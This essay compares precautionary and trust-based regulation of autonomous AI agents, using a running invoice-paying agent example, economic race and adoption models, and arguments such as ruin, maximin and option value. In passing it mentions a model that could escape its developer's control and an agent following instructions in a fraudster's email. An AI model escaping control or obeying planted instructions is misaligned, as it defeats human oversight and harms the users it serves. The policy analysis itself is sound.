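# Precautionary and trust-based regulation of increasingly autonomous AI

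## What precaution and trust mean in AI regulation

Precautionary regulation and trust-based regulation are two ways for a government to handle a technology before anyone knows whether it is safe. A precautionary regulator restricts a system until evidence of its safety meets a set standard. A trust-based regulator lets the system proceed, relying on the developer's judgement or the system's record, and corrects harm afterwards. Both approaches began outside artificial intelligence (AI). Precaution grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the trust-based approach draws heavily on how the United States treated the early internet. Either approach is only a default until the safety question is settled, which can take a long time with AI.

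Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent on Monday. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, and this one can send email, spend money from a customer's account and change the software on the customer's computers. It did well in most tests, but in a few trial runs it paid invoices it should have queried, and the company does not know how often that would happen across a million customers.

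A precautionary regulator would keep the agent off the market, or allow its release only with payments switched off, until the company produced better evidence. A trust-based regulator would let Monday's release go ahead, perhaps ask for reports of anything that went wrong, and order refunds or a recall if customers lost money. Even if the two regulators agreed on every fact about the agent, including how likely it is to do damage, they would still give opposite orders because they disagree about who should bear the loss when the evidence is inconclusive.

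### Four questions to ask of any rule

| | Precautionary posture | Trust-based posture |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, who must show that the system is safe enough | The regulator or the injured party, who must show harm or a serious prospect of it |
| What counts as evidence? | Tests and analysis from before release that meet a fixed standard | The developer's own assessment, and the system's record in use |
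| What happens when evidence is missing? | The restriction stays | The system stays in use |
| Who can stop the system? | The regulator, by withholding permission | The developer at any time, a regulator or court after harm |

The party that bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and it loses if there is none. The row on missing evidence is therefore the most important. When evidence is plentiful, the postures lead to similar decisions. For example, any regulator would ban an agent that emptied the customer's account in every trial.

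An article in Communications of the ACM presents AI policy as a choice between limits or bans in advance and intervention after the fact. Most real regimes mix the answers in the table. A government can let developers release systems on their own judgement and still keep the power to order a shutdown. Under the mixture known as "trust but verify", developers design their own safeguards and outsiders check the developers' claims.

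Uncertainty alone favours neither precaution nor trust until a rule determines which side loses when the evidence is unsettled, so both sides can cite it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, treats the unsettled science of existential threats from AI as a possible ground for precautionary regulation, and criticises opponents of regulation for citing the same unsettled science as a reason to do nothing.

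### Weak, strong and super-strong precaution

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions, and they differ enough that people who argue about it are often arguing about different rules.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." to put off cost-effective measures against it. This does little more than remove one excuse for delay, since a government that relies on it still has to identify a serious threat and a measure worth its cost. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof.

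The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove that a product had hurt them. The Wingspread statement moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity. It also drops two of Rio's conditions, since it covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and does not mention cost-effectiveness. It does not specify how much proof is enough, so a regulator who adopted its wording could ask the agent's developer for either a month or ten years of trials.

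Super-strong precaution fills that gap with the highest standard available, stricter than the one criminal courts use. It prohibits the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. No finite number of trials can show that the agent will never make a harmful payment, so for the company in the example this amounts to a permanent ban. Super-strong precaution may also be inconsistent. If the agent would also have patched security holes in its customers' computers, banning it carries a risk too, and a regulator who must avoid every unproven risk can neither permit the agent nor forbid it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the OECD cites on this point, has written of the principle's potential "paralysing effect".

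Critics of the precautionary principle tend to criticize this version. Thierer and Wilt's *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for policymakers, defines the principle as the belief that innovations should wait until developers can show that they "will not cause any harms". The Rio Declaration does not require developers to show this.

### Permissionless innovation and the innovation principle

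Permissionless innovation is the plainest form of the trust-based default. Thierer and Wilt define it as letting people experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and dealing with problems later, if they develop at all. To deal with those problems, they look to existing law, insurance, competition and industry codes of conduct. They make an exception where harm would be clear, catastrophic, immediate and irreversible.

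Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), also by Adam Thierer, applies the idea to AI under the motto "innocent until proven guilty". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, defends a similar idea, the "innovation principle", in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It argues that the great majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them and intervene case by case, when other forces will not suffice and the potential harm is more than minor.

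These positions are strong, but they allow exceptions. ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power and thinks it legitimate to regulate self-driving cars for safety. The Technology Liberation Front essay accepts precaution for autonomous weapons, but ITIF lists a ban on those weapons among the precautionary mistakes, so even allies disagree about the exceptions. An exception for catastrophe also leaves open who must show that a given system falls under it. Thierer says the critics must, through a risk analysis that weighs benefits as well as costs.

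European officials use a much weaker innovation principle. The European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank, proposed it in 2013. In the wording given by Leonard (2016) in *The Innovation Principle*, lawmakers should ensure that the effect of any new legislation on innovation is "assessed and addressed". "Addressed" could be read to mean that no law may ever slow an innovation down. Under the more modest current version, in the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, officials consider innovation when they prepare and implement EU law, while upholding Europe's standards.

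Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, examined 219 of the European Commission's impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 and found that 40 (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reported 35% for 2017–2018. Different people did the two counts, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but 18% is low for a check that is supposed to be routine.

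### Why the weak versions fit together

Weak precaution and the weak innovation principle both concern what a regulator must weigh. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that a person must approve every payment above €500. The rule would prevent a fraud that has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and would cost customers €50 million, an expected loss of €5 million. The delays would cost customers €2 million. Under the Rio Declaration, the regulator may not wait until the one-in-ten estimate is certain. Under the weak innovation principle, it must count the €2 million. The regulator can obey both, and adopts the rule. If the delays would cost €20 million, it can still obey both, and looks for a cheaper rule. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how to decide on noisy evidence, turns this kind of comparison into a formal threshold.

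The strong versions of precaution and trust cannot be weighed together in this way. Under Wingspread, the company must prove that its agent is safe, while under permissionless innovation, critics must prove that it is dangerous. At first neither can, so Wingspread would keep the agent in the laboratory and permissionless innovation would allow its release. More data might eventually end the disagreement, but both principles are meant to guide decisions made before the data arrive.

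The conflict between super-strong precaution and super-strong trust is about more than the burden of proof. Ordinary decision theory assumes continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This means that a small enough chance of something terrible is worth taking for a large enough benefit. A regulator who refuses any chance of serious damage, however large the benefit, rejects that assumption, as does one who refuses any loss of innovation. If two people each hold a value that nothing can outweigh, they cannot compromise by trading one value off against the other.

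Herbosch (2026) argues that sweeping value-driven regulation and hands-off policy both fail to achieve their own aims, and proposes narrow procedural safeguards instead, such as robust documentation and clear accountability. Anyone who holds the weak principles could accept these safeguards. However, they don't settle what to do in the hard case where the documentation is flawless but shows that nobody knows how the agent will behave.

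### Trust in the developer and trust in the system

Trust-based regulation can rest on trust in the developer or in the AI system, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A developer that publishes every failed test and has never hidden an incident deserves trust even if its agent does not. The agent may do well in trials but badly in an office where it mistakes instructions in a fraudster's email for its owner's. Conversely, a company that hides complaints may have an agent that has paid ten million invoices with hardly an error. A regulator could reasonably let that agent keep paying invoices, but would be foolish to trust the company's claims about the next update. A track record is evidence about only one version of a system in one kind of use, so when the system changes, the regulator must again rely on the developer.

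The public may well confuse trust in a company with trust in its AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites earlier research in which people with more trust in technology corporations preferred more corporate self-regulation. That preference is natural, but trust in a firm is weak evidence of how its model will act when given access to a bank account.

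Thierer and Wilt ask for less trust in either than one might expect. They place much of their confidence in courts, insurers and competitors to correct problems afterwards. That requires somebody to pay for the harm, but the same checklist recommends some immunity for makers of general-purpose technologies when third parties misuse them. Makers would presumably remain liable for the agent's own errors. But when an agent acts on a vague instruction, misuse and malfunction can be hard to tell apart.

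### What autonomy adds

Autonomy is how much a system does, and with what access, without a person approving each step. It comes in degrees and depends on the set-up as well as the model. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send has little autonomy. The same model has more if it is given the password to the mailbox. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and consumer versions write email and shop from their owners' accounts.

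Small error rates compound over long chains of action. An agent that has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and never notices, completes a hundred-step task without a slip only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so the true figure will usually be higher, but the risk still grows with the length of the task. Wider access lets a mistake in one system cause harm in another. An agent with access to both a mailbox and a bank account, for example, may pay a forged invoice that arrives by email. People also check less of the work, because a customer who had to approve every step would save little effort by delegating. The effects also become harder to reverse. A user can delete a bad draft but can't unsend an email that the recipient has read, and a bank may or may not recover a payment.

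Connections between systems make this worse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that a cost-benefit test, which critics commonly say precaution fails, can favour precaution where AI is tightly interconnected with other systems and failures can cascade. The paper leaves the thresholds to future work. An invoice-paying agent in one office is nowhere near the catastrophic, irreversible harm for which even Thierer and Wilt would allow targeted rules, though a million copies with the same flaw are somewhat closer to it.

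### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence can leave a technology harder to control, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, whole economies depended on cars.

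The company can still redesign any part of the agent before releasing it on Monday. Two years later, it would have excellent data on wrong payments, but the agent would be harder to change because customers would have let their accounts clerks go. This creates a problem for both approaches. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up, so a precautionary regulator may be demanding evidence that only a release could produce. A trust-based regulator gets that evidence but is betting that correction will still be practical.

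Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling list related remedies, including keeping options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error. For the agent, that might mean starting with a few thousand customers, setting a spending cap, and keeping the clerks on for a year.

Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought was unknowable. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. The objection is good, though it is weaker for software, where logs and spending caps are cheap. It is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because no one can recall the copies.

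Croy replies that there is a middle ground between ignorance and hindsight. The electric car was new in 1990, but forecasters could say far more about it than anyone could about the car in 1908. Using an AI agent to pay invoices is fairly similar to the electric car in 1990, because banks already know a great deal about how payments go wrong. Letting the same agent rewrite its customers' software, unsupervised, in a million offices at once is closer to the car in 1908, because its effects are much harder to predict.

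## The case for requiring evidence of safety first

Four independent arguments support requiring developers to supply evidence of safety before a release. They are based on the possibility of ruin, the developer's better information, competitive pressure, and the value of keeping a decision open. Some apply much more broadly than others. The ruin argument covers only systems that could do permanent damage on a vast scale, while the information argument would also apply to an agent that pays invoices, and even to ordinary products such as toasters.

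### Ruin

A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, because there is nothing left to bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, rest the case for precaution on losses of this kind, which they call ruin. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some actions carry a chance of ruin, meaning damage that spreads through a whole system and never heals.
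2. Ruin is infinitely bad, because the loss goes on for ever. No finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.
3. Experience cannot warn anyone in time, since the first clear evidence of ruin is the ruin itself.

They conclude that anyone proposing such an action must first show, with near-certainty, that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Another argument for requiring evidence of safety first is that small risks accumulate. A regulator who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin because it is small has no reason to refuse the next one. After 10,000 such approvals the chance of ruin is about 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%, so a policy of accepting small risks can be reckless even if each approval looks reasonable. This is the best part of the case, and it works without any infinities. It assumes, however, that the risk per approval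 stays roughly constant. If each approval carried half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000, so a lot depends on whether safety research reduces the danger as fast as developers add to it.

The argument goes wrong in its second premise, that ruin is infinitely bad. If that were true, a one-in-ten chance of ruin would be as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance, and a regulator would have no grounds for preferring the safer of two systems. Banning AI would not avoid the problem, because there is also a tiny chance that a future pandemic will kill everyone unless AI helps design the vaccine. A defender can repair the premise by treating ruin as enormously bad instead of infinitely bad. The repaired argument still justifies expensive precautions against small risks, but it allows regulators to weigh probabilities and benefits.

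Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because nature has already run them trillions of times, a record that new technologies lack. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops but regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. They also reject the argument that years of use without disaster are evidence of safety. On that view, a developer could never meet the burden of proof with a track record, so putting a technology in the ruin category largely decides the case against it. That is a lot to rest on one judgement, especially one they think can be made from theory without data.

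Most AI systems don't belong in the category. The invoice-paying agent could lose a great deal of money, but banks and courts would keep working. A model that could help someone design a pandemic pathogen, or that could escape its developer's control, is a better candidate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is weak evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is, but decent evidence that it is plausible.

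### Maximin

The maximin rule leads to precaution without infinite losses. To apply it, a regulator looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life this is hopeless, since nobody who followed it would cross a road to collect a prize. The philosopher John Rawls therefore accepted it only under special conditions. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, who works on climate ethics, built a version of the precautionary principle out of them. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, place it among a growing number of proposals for a principle that covers only catastrophes. Gardiner would use maximin where all of the following hold:

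- The decision-makers have no probabilities that they can rely on.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The invoice agent clearly fails this test, because banks have decades of data on payment errors and a bad year for the agent would be expensive but tolerable. For a much more capable system, the conditions on probabilities and unacceptable outcomes look plausible, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. Somebody who expects AI to cure most cancers cares very much about gains above the guaranteed minimum, so maximin does not apply for that person. The usual reply is that precaution only postpones the cures, so society loses a few years of benefit rather than all of it. That is reasonable for a two-year delay, but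 it is a weak answer to a patient who will die within a year.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to worst cases. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the odds were bad when nobody can assign precise probabilities. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. Better data would eventually remove the first reason but not the second, so a risk-avoidant regulator could still refuse a developer who supplied perfect statistics.

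*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, and instead examines the variety of precautionary practices in navigation. Applying maximin one case at a time can also cause harm. A health regulator might reject fifty diagnostic tools because each could, at worst, miss a fatal disease. Together, these cautious refusals could leave patients with worse care than if the regulator had approved all fifty.

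### The developer's better information

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to examine France's plans for underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court dismissed the request. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, partly because a state complaining of irreversible damage may be unable to prove it when the state threatening the damage holds most of the necessary information. He thought that the precautionary principle had developed to deal with this difficulty, and that once New Zealand had made out an initial case, France should have had to answer it.

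The same reasoning applies to AI with little change. Its first premise is that the developer holds most of the evidence or can get it most easily. The company with the invoice agent has the training data, the logs of every trial, and the agent itself months before anyone else sees it. The second premise is that a party that benefits from missing evidence has little reason to look for it. If the regulator has to prove that the agent is dangerous, the company benefits from running fewer trials. Failures the company hasn't examined count against it only if it has to prove that the agent is safe. The developer should therefore carry the burden of proof, even if the possible harm is modest.

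In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach for the most capable models. They would set risk limits with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, use an "affirmative safety" approach to encourage compliance, and err on the side of safety where data are scarce.

I think the premises are sound, but they don't fully support the conclusion. If the trouble is that the company has the logs, a regulator can require it to disclose them and still let Monday's release go ahead. The argument is also weaker when the information does not exist yet. Before release, nobody, including the company, knows how the agent will behave across a million customers, so putting the burden on the company has to rest on a different claim, that it is better placed than the regulator to find out. Shifting the burden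 produces more evidence, but that evidence can't be trusted without outside checks, because a company that both bears the burden and controls the evidence has a motive to show its best trials and withhold the others.

### Competition

Suppose the company would like another three months of trials, but it knows that a rival is about to release a similar agent. The argument from competition starts here:

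1. A developer that takes longer over safety risks losing customers to a faster one.
2. If something goes badly wrong, much of the harm falls on other people.
3. So each developer will take less care than all of them together would choose.
4. A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for taking care.

The conclusion is that governments should require evidence of safety from everyone and not leave the timing to each firm.

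*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

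The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets how strongly the prize attracts the labs so that they choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows what would have to be true of real labs if they raced, not that they will race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Labs are impatient, and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates, but those two factors alone would make a lab refuse the extra month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. The prize has to account for the rest of the labs' unwillingness to wait.

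The common rule is also much more drastic than "69 months" suggests. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing power delays arrival by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months, which offsets most of the cut. By the model's formula, extending the race to 69 months requires cutting research to less than 0.1% of computing power, which is closer to halting research than to slowing it. Milder rules reduce the risk less. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

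One careful lab changes little, since its rivals slow down only partly. Anthropic seems to agree, arguing in a report that Fudan University summarises that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

However, carelessness doesn't always benefit competing firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit, with no government involved. The firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (the only pattern that neither firm would want to depart from). When it is high, the only equilibrium is restraint, in which the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate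 levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

So the third premise fails when firms face a large enough danger to themselves and can see it. The model still leaves plenty of room for regulation, because firms slow down only for a disaster that would put them out of business, and not for harm that is serious for the public but survivable for the company, such as a wave of misdirected payments. If this is right, competition is the best argument for rules against moderate dangers but a weaker one for rules against the very worst. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until deployment, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This supports transparency about models that companies have not yet deployed, whoever bears the burden of proof.

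The fourth premise also has a gap. A national rule binds national firms, but a lab abroad can carry on. The argument therefore supports a rule that covers all the competitors, which for the most advanced AI means an international one. It also doesn't show that the rule should require evidence of safety, since a tax or a cap on research would remove the advantage of rushing just as well.

### Option value

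A regulator that delays a release can still allow it later, but may be unable to undo a release that goes wrong. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out what this difference is worth in 1974, using the example of developing a wilderness. Development is hard to reverse, and people may later learn that the land was more valuable untouched. Comparing only the expected benefits of building and not building leaves out option value, which is the value of still being able to act on what people learn.

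The argument for precaution depends on three premises: the harm is irreversible, the regulator will learn something by waiting that could change the decision, and the value of learning it outweighs the disadvantages of delay. If all three hold, the regulator should wait for the evidence.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe and yielding a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of being harmful and causing an irreversible loss of 50. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 2.

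| Choice | If safe (0.9) | If harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 8 | −50 | 2.2 |

Releasing now is a good bet, with an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting is still better if it reveals the truth, because the regulator can then avoid the loss of 50. If waiting reveals nothing, the regulator loses 1.8 by delaying. If the year has a chance *r* of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 2.2 + 5*r*, which is more than 4 when *r* is above 0.36. So a regulator that wants to delay this system should be able to explain why the year has a better than one-in-three chance of settling the question, including who will use the time to run the right tests.

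The size of the irreversible loss matters just as much. If the regulator could withdraw a harmful system quickly enough to cut the loss from 50 to 5, releasing now would be worth 8.5, more than even a perfectly informative delay. The two options are worth the same when the loss is 18.

The example adds up gains and losses without accounting for people's attitudes to risk, which make the result less clear-cut. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed this in 2000, in an economic interpretation of the precautionary principle. In their model, a society's consumption today may prove harmful later. The prospect of better science can make that society less careful now, because if it expects to understand the danger soon, it also expects to cope with it better and can accept more risk in the meantime.

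Which effect is stronger depends on risk aversion, the dislike of a gamble, and prudence, the tendency to save when the future is uncertain. Expecting to learn more justifies stronger precaution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a utility function *u* of consumption *c*, risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″. In a form that economists often use, where *u*′ = *c*^(−γ), these are γ/*c* and (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. The condition fails for the values of γ above 1 that economists commonly use. In such cases irreversibility still favours caution, but it has to outweigh the effect of expecting to learn more, which favours less caution.

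Holding back a system is only one way to keep options open. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that governments should start building the capacity to regulate now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Hiring people who can test models is a small burden compared with a year's delay, and it raises the chance that regulators will learn something from any later delay.

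### Economic models of adoption

Economists have modeled the same trade-off to study how fast a whole economy should adopt AI. They disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be slow at first and speed up later. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and if the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology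 is disastrous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster growth calls for slower adoption in the model, because the potential damage grows along with the technology's capability. And when growth is rapid, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. This result holds only when the damage from a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

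These adoption times are not forecasts. The example starts with the new technology exactly as good as the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing for the risk. The paper's equation implies that in the 2.6% case no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years. Adoption should start sooner if the new technology is already much more productive at the outset. Acemoglu and Lensman list other limits, including their assumptions that society is neutral about risk and that regulating how people use the technology cannot prevent misuse. Their finding that private firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage is more robust. A tax that varies by sector can correct this, as can a rule that makes the most dangerous sectors wait while others go ahead.

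They also assume that knowledge comes with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changes that one assumption and reaches a different answer. His model has two periods, and harm shows up only if people adopt AI in the first. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 3, the chance that AI is harmful is 0.4, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Adopting now has an expected loss of 0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.6 it is not, and the second period then adds 0.9. The total expected gain is 0.34, so society should adopt at once, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

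That calculation assumes society can abandon AI if it proves harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the same numbers give a loss of 0.38, and the best choice is not to adopt. Gans finds that in this case the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious but can lead a pessimist to adopt a little to find out. The case for learning through use therefore applies mostly to reversible systems. The type of harm also matters, because laboratory tests can show whether a model helps with making weapons, but not what a tutoring program will do to a generation of pupils.

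People learn about real technologies in both ways, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back down, and it takes more risk than society would like. The regulator sees less of the evidence than the firm does. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that moves as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose based on its own evidence, and the firm is free to go slower. If a risk-loving firm holds back, it probably knows something alarming, and society gains from letting it. The regulator never has to get the firm to reveal what it knows, which eases the problem that troubled Weeramantry. The drawback is that a firm with private proof that its system is safe still has to wait.

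Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. That may be true, but a good outcome is poor evidence against waiting. In the worked example above, nine out of ten immediate releases turn out fine, but waiting for a reliable answer is still the better policy.

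### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein developed his objection that precaution paralyses regulators, since restriction carries risks too. He argues that the principle still seems to give advice because people notice the risks of a new thing and overlook the risks of going without it.

The complaint is correct about the strongest versions of the principle. It does not apply to the option-value argument, which already includes the losses from delay. Defenders of the versions in between have two main replies.

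One response is to limit the principle to catastrophe, as Gardiner and Taleb and colleagues do, and as Sunstein was himself willing to do in a qualified form. Most options carry some risk, but few carry a risk of catastrophe, so the principle will usually forbid only one side. The philosopher Neil Manson objects that, with enough imagination, anyone can find a catastrophe on the other side as well. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave humanity defenceless against an asteroid. Scholars of precaution generally respond by counting only realistic possibilities, and Hopster says they all seem to agree on this. That rules out the asteroid scenario, but not the realistic concern that if careful countries slow down, a careless one will build the dangerous system first.

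The other reply is proportionality. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, asks a regulator to set one standard for how serious and well supported a threat must be, and to apply it to both the danger and the remedy. A precaution that would itself count as a threat under that standard is ruled out, and the regulator picks the least burdensome of the remaining precautions that work. Suppose the standard for the invoice agent is a realistic chance of losing €50 million. Unrestricted release is ruled out because a fraud could cost that much. A total ban might be ruled out too, if the agent would have closed security holes that thieves are about to use. Letting the agent patch software freely while a person approves large payments is allowed, so a regulator can use the principle to reach a definite decision.

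Proportionality doesn't help a regulator choose when every available option fails the standard. If a regulator believes that both releasing a system and holding it back risk catastrophe, no form of the precautionary principle settles the choice. The regulator has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and decide on that basis.

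## The case for trusting developers and correcting harm afterwards

Supporters of a trust-based default think the most useful evidence about how likely a catastrophe is comes from letting people use the technology. They also argue that delay harms people too, that fixed rules become outdated, and that approval regimes favour big companies. They want to replace approval with penalties after harm occurs, mainly through lawsuits. Lawsuits deter some harms well but others hardly at all.

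### Learning through use

In the Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer argues that engineers improve a product largely by finding out how it fails, so a rule that forbids them to try it also keeps them from learning from its failures. Rules made in advance can restrict products because of dangers that never occur, and can miss dangers that nobody imagined. For example, a committee could list many frauds that might fool the invoice agent and still not foresee that an honest supplier's new letterhead could make the agent read a phone number as an account number.

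People learn from the use of AI only if somebody records what happens. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the organisations using AI hold the information about how it behaves in practice, and that often nobody collects it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related complaint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports and so contains the failures that journalists chose to cover. A million offices could each lose a little money to the same flaw, and society would not learn from the harm unless somebody added up the losses.

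Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to seek out the evidence, partly by requiring companies to report harmful incidents. This requirement is a light burden, and a trust-based regime is hard to defend without it. Reporting doesn't help with a disaster too severe to recover from, but Thierer accepts precaution in those cases anyway. It also does little for the first customers harmed. If an agent bankrupts a small firm, fixing the agent a month later may protect other customers, but it doesn't help that firm.

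### Benefits that nobody sees

*Counterpoint*, an article in Communications of the ACM, compares AI to medicines. People harmed by a dangerous drug that a regulator approved can be identified and can sue, while those who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it could have saved them. Officials hear much more about harm from approved drugs than about harm from delays, so they will tend to be too strict. The article also estimates the deaths from delaying driverless cars, but those figures depend on an old forecast that such cars could cut road deaths by up to 90%.

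But averted disasters are invisible too. If a regulator blocks an agent that would have emptied 10,000 accounts, the customers don't thank the regulator, while the company complains loudly. So it isn't obvious whether officials lean towards caution or permission. Estimates of an unreleased product's benefits are also guesses, and they often come from the seller. Supporters can reply that regulators should estimate benefits and harms by the same standard. That seems right, but it supports careful accounting more than permission by default.

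The public appears willing to accept some delay. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. But people answering a poll haven't had to estimate how much would be lost through the delay.

### Rules that age and rules that entrench

Many rules for advanced AI apply only to models above a technical threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were among the most capable of their time. As the technology improves, the same thresholds start to cover smaller companies that nobody meant to regulate. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so by the time a regulator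 approves a model, customers may have stopped using it.

Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some old rules, such as a ban on selling spoiled meat, need no update. Ball's examples are better, but they only count against rules that specify technical details, and a rule can require evidence of safety without doing so. Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues for application-specific rules, because regulators designed the existing risk frameworks for an earlier kind of AI. Even such rules can be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a "high-risk" label for all of insurance would cover both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms.

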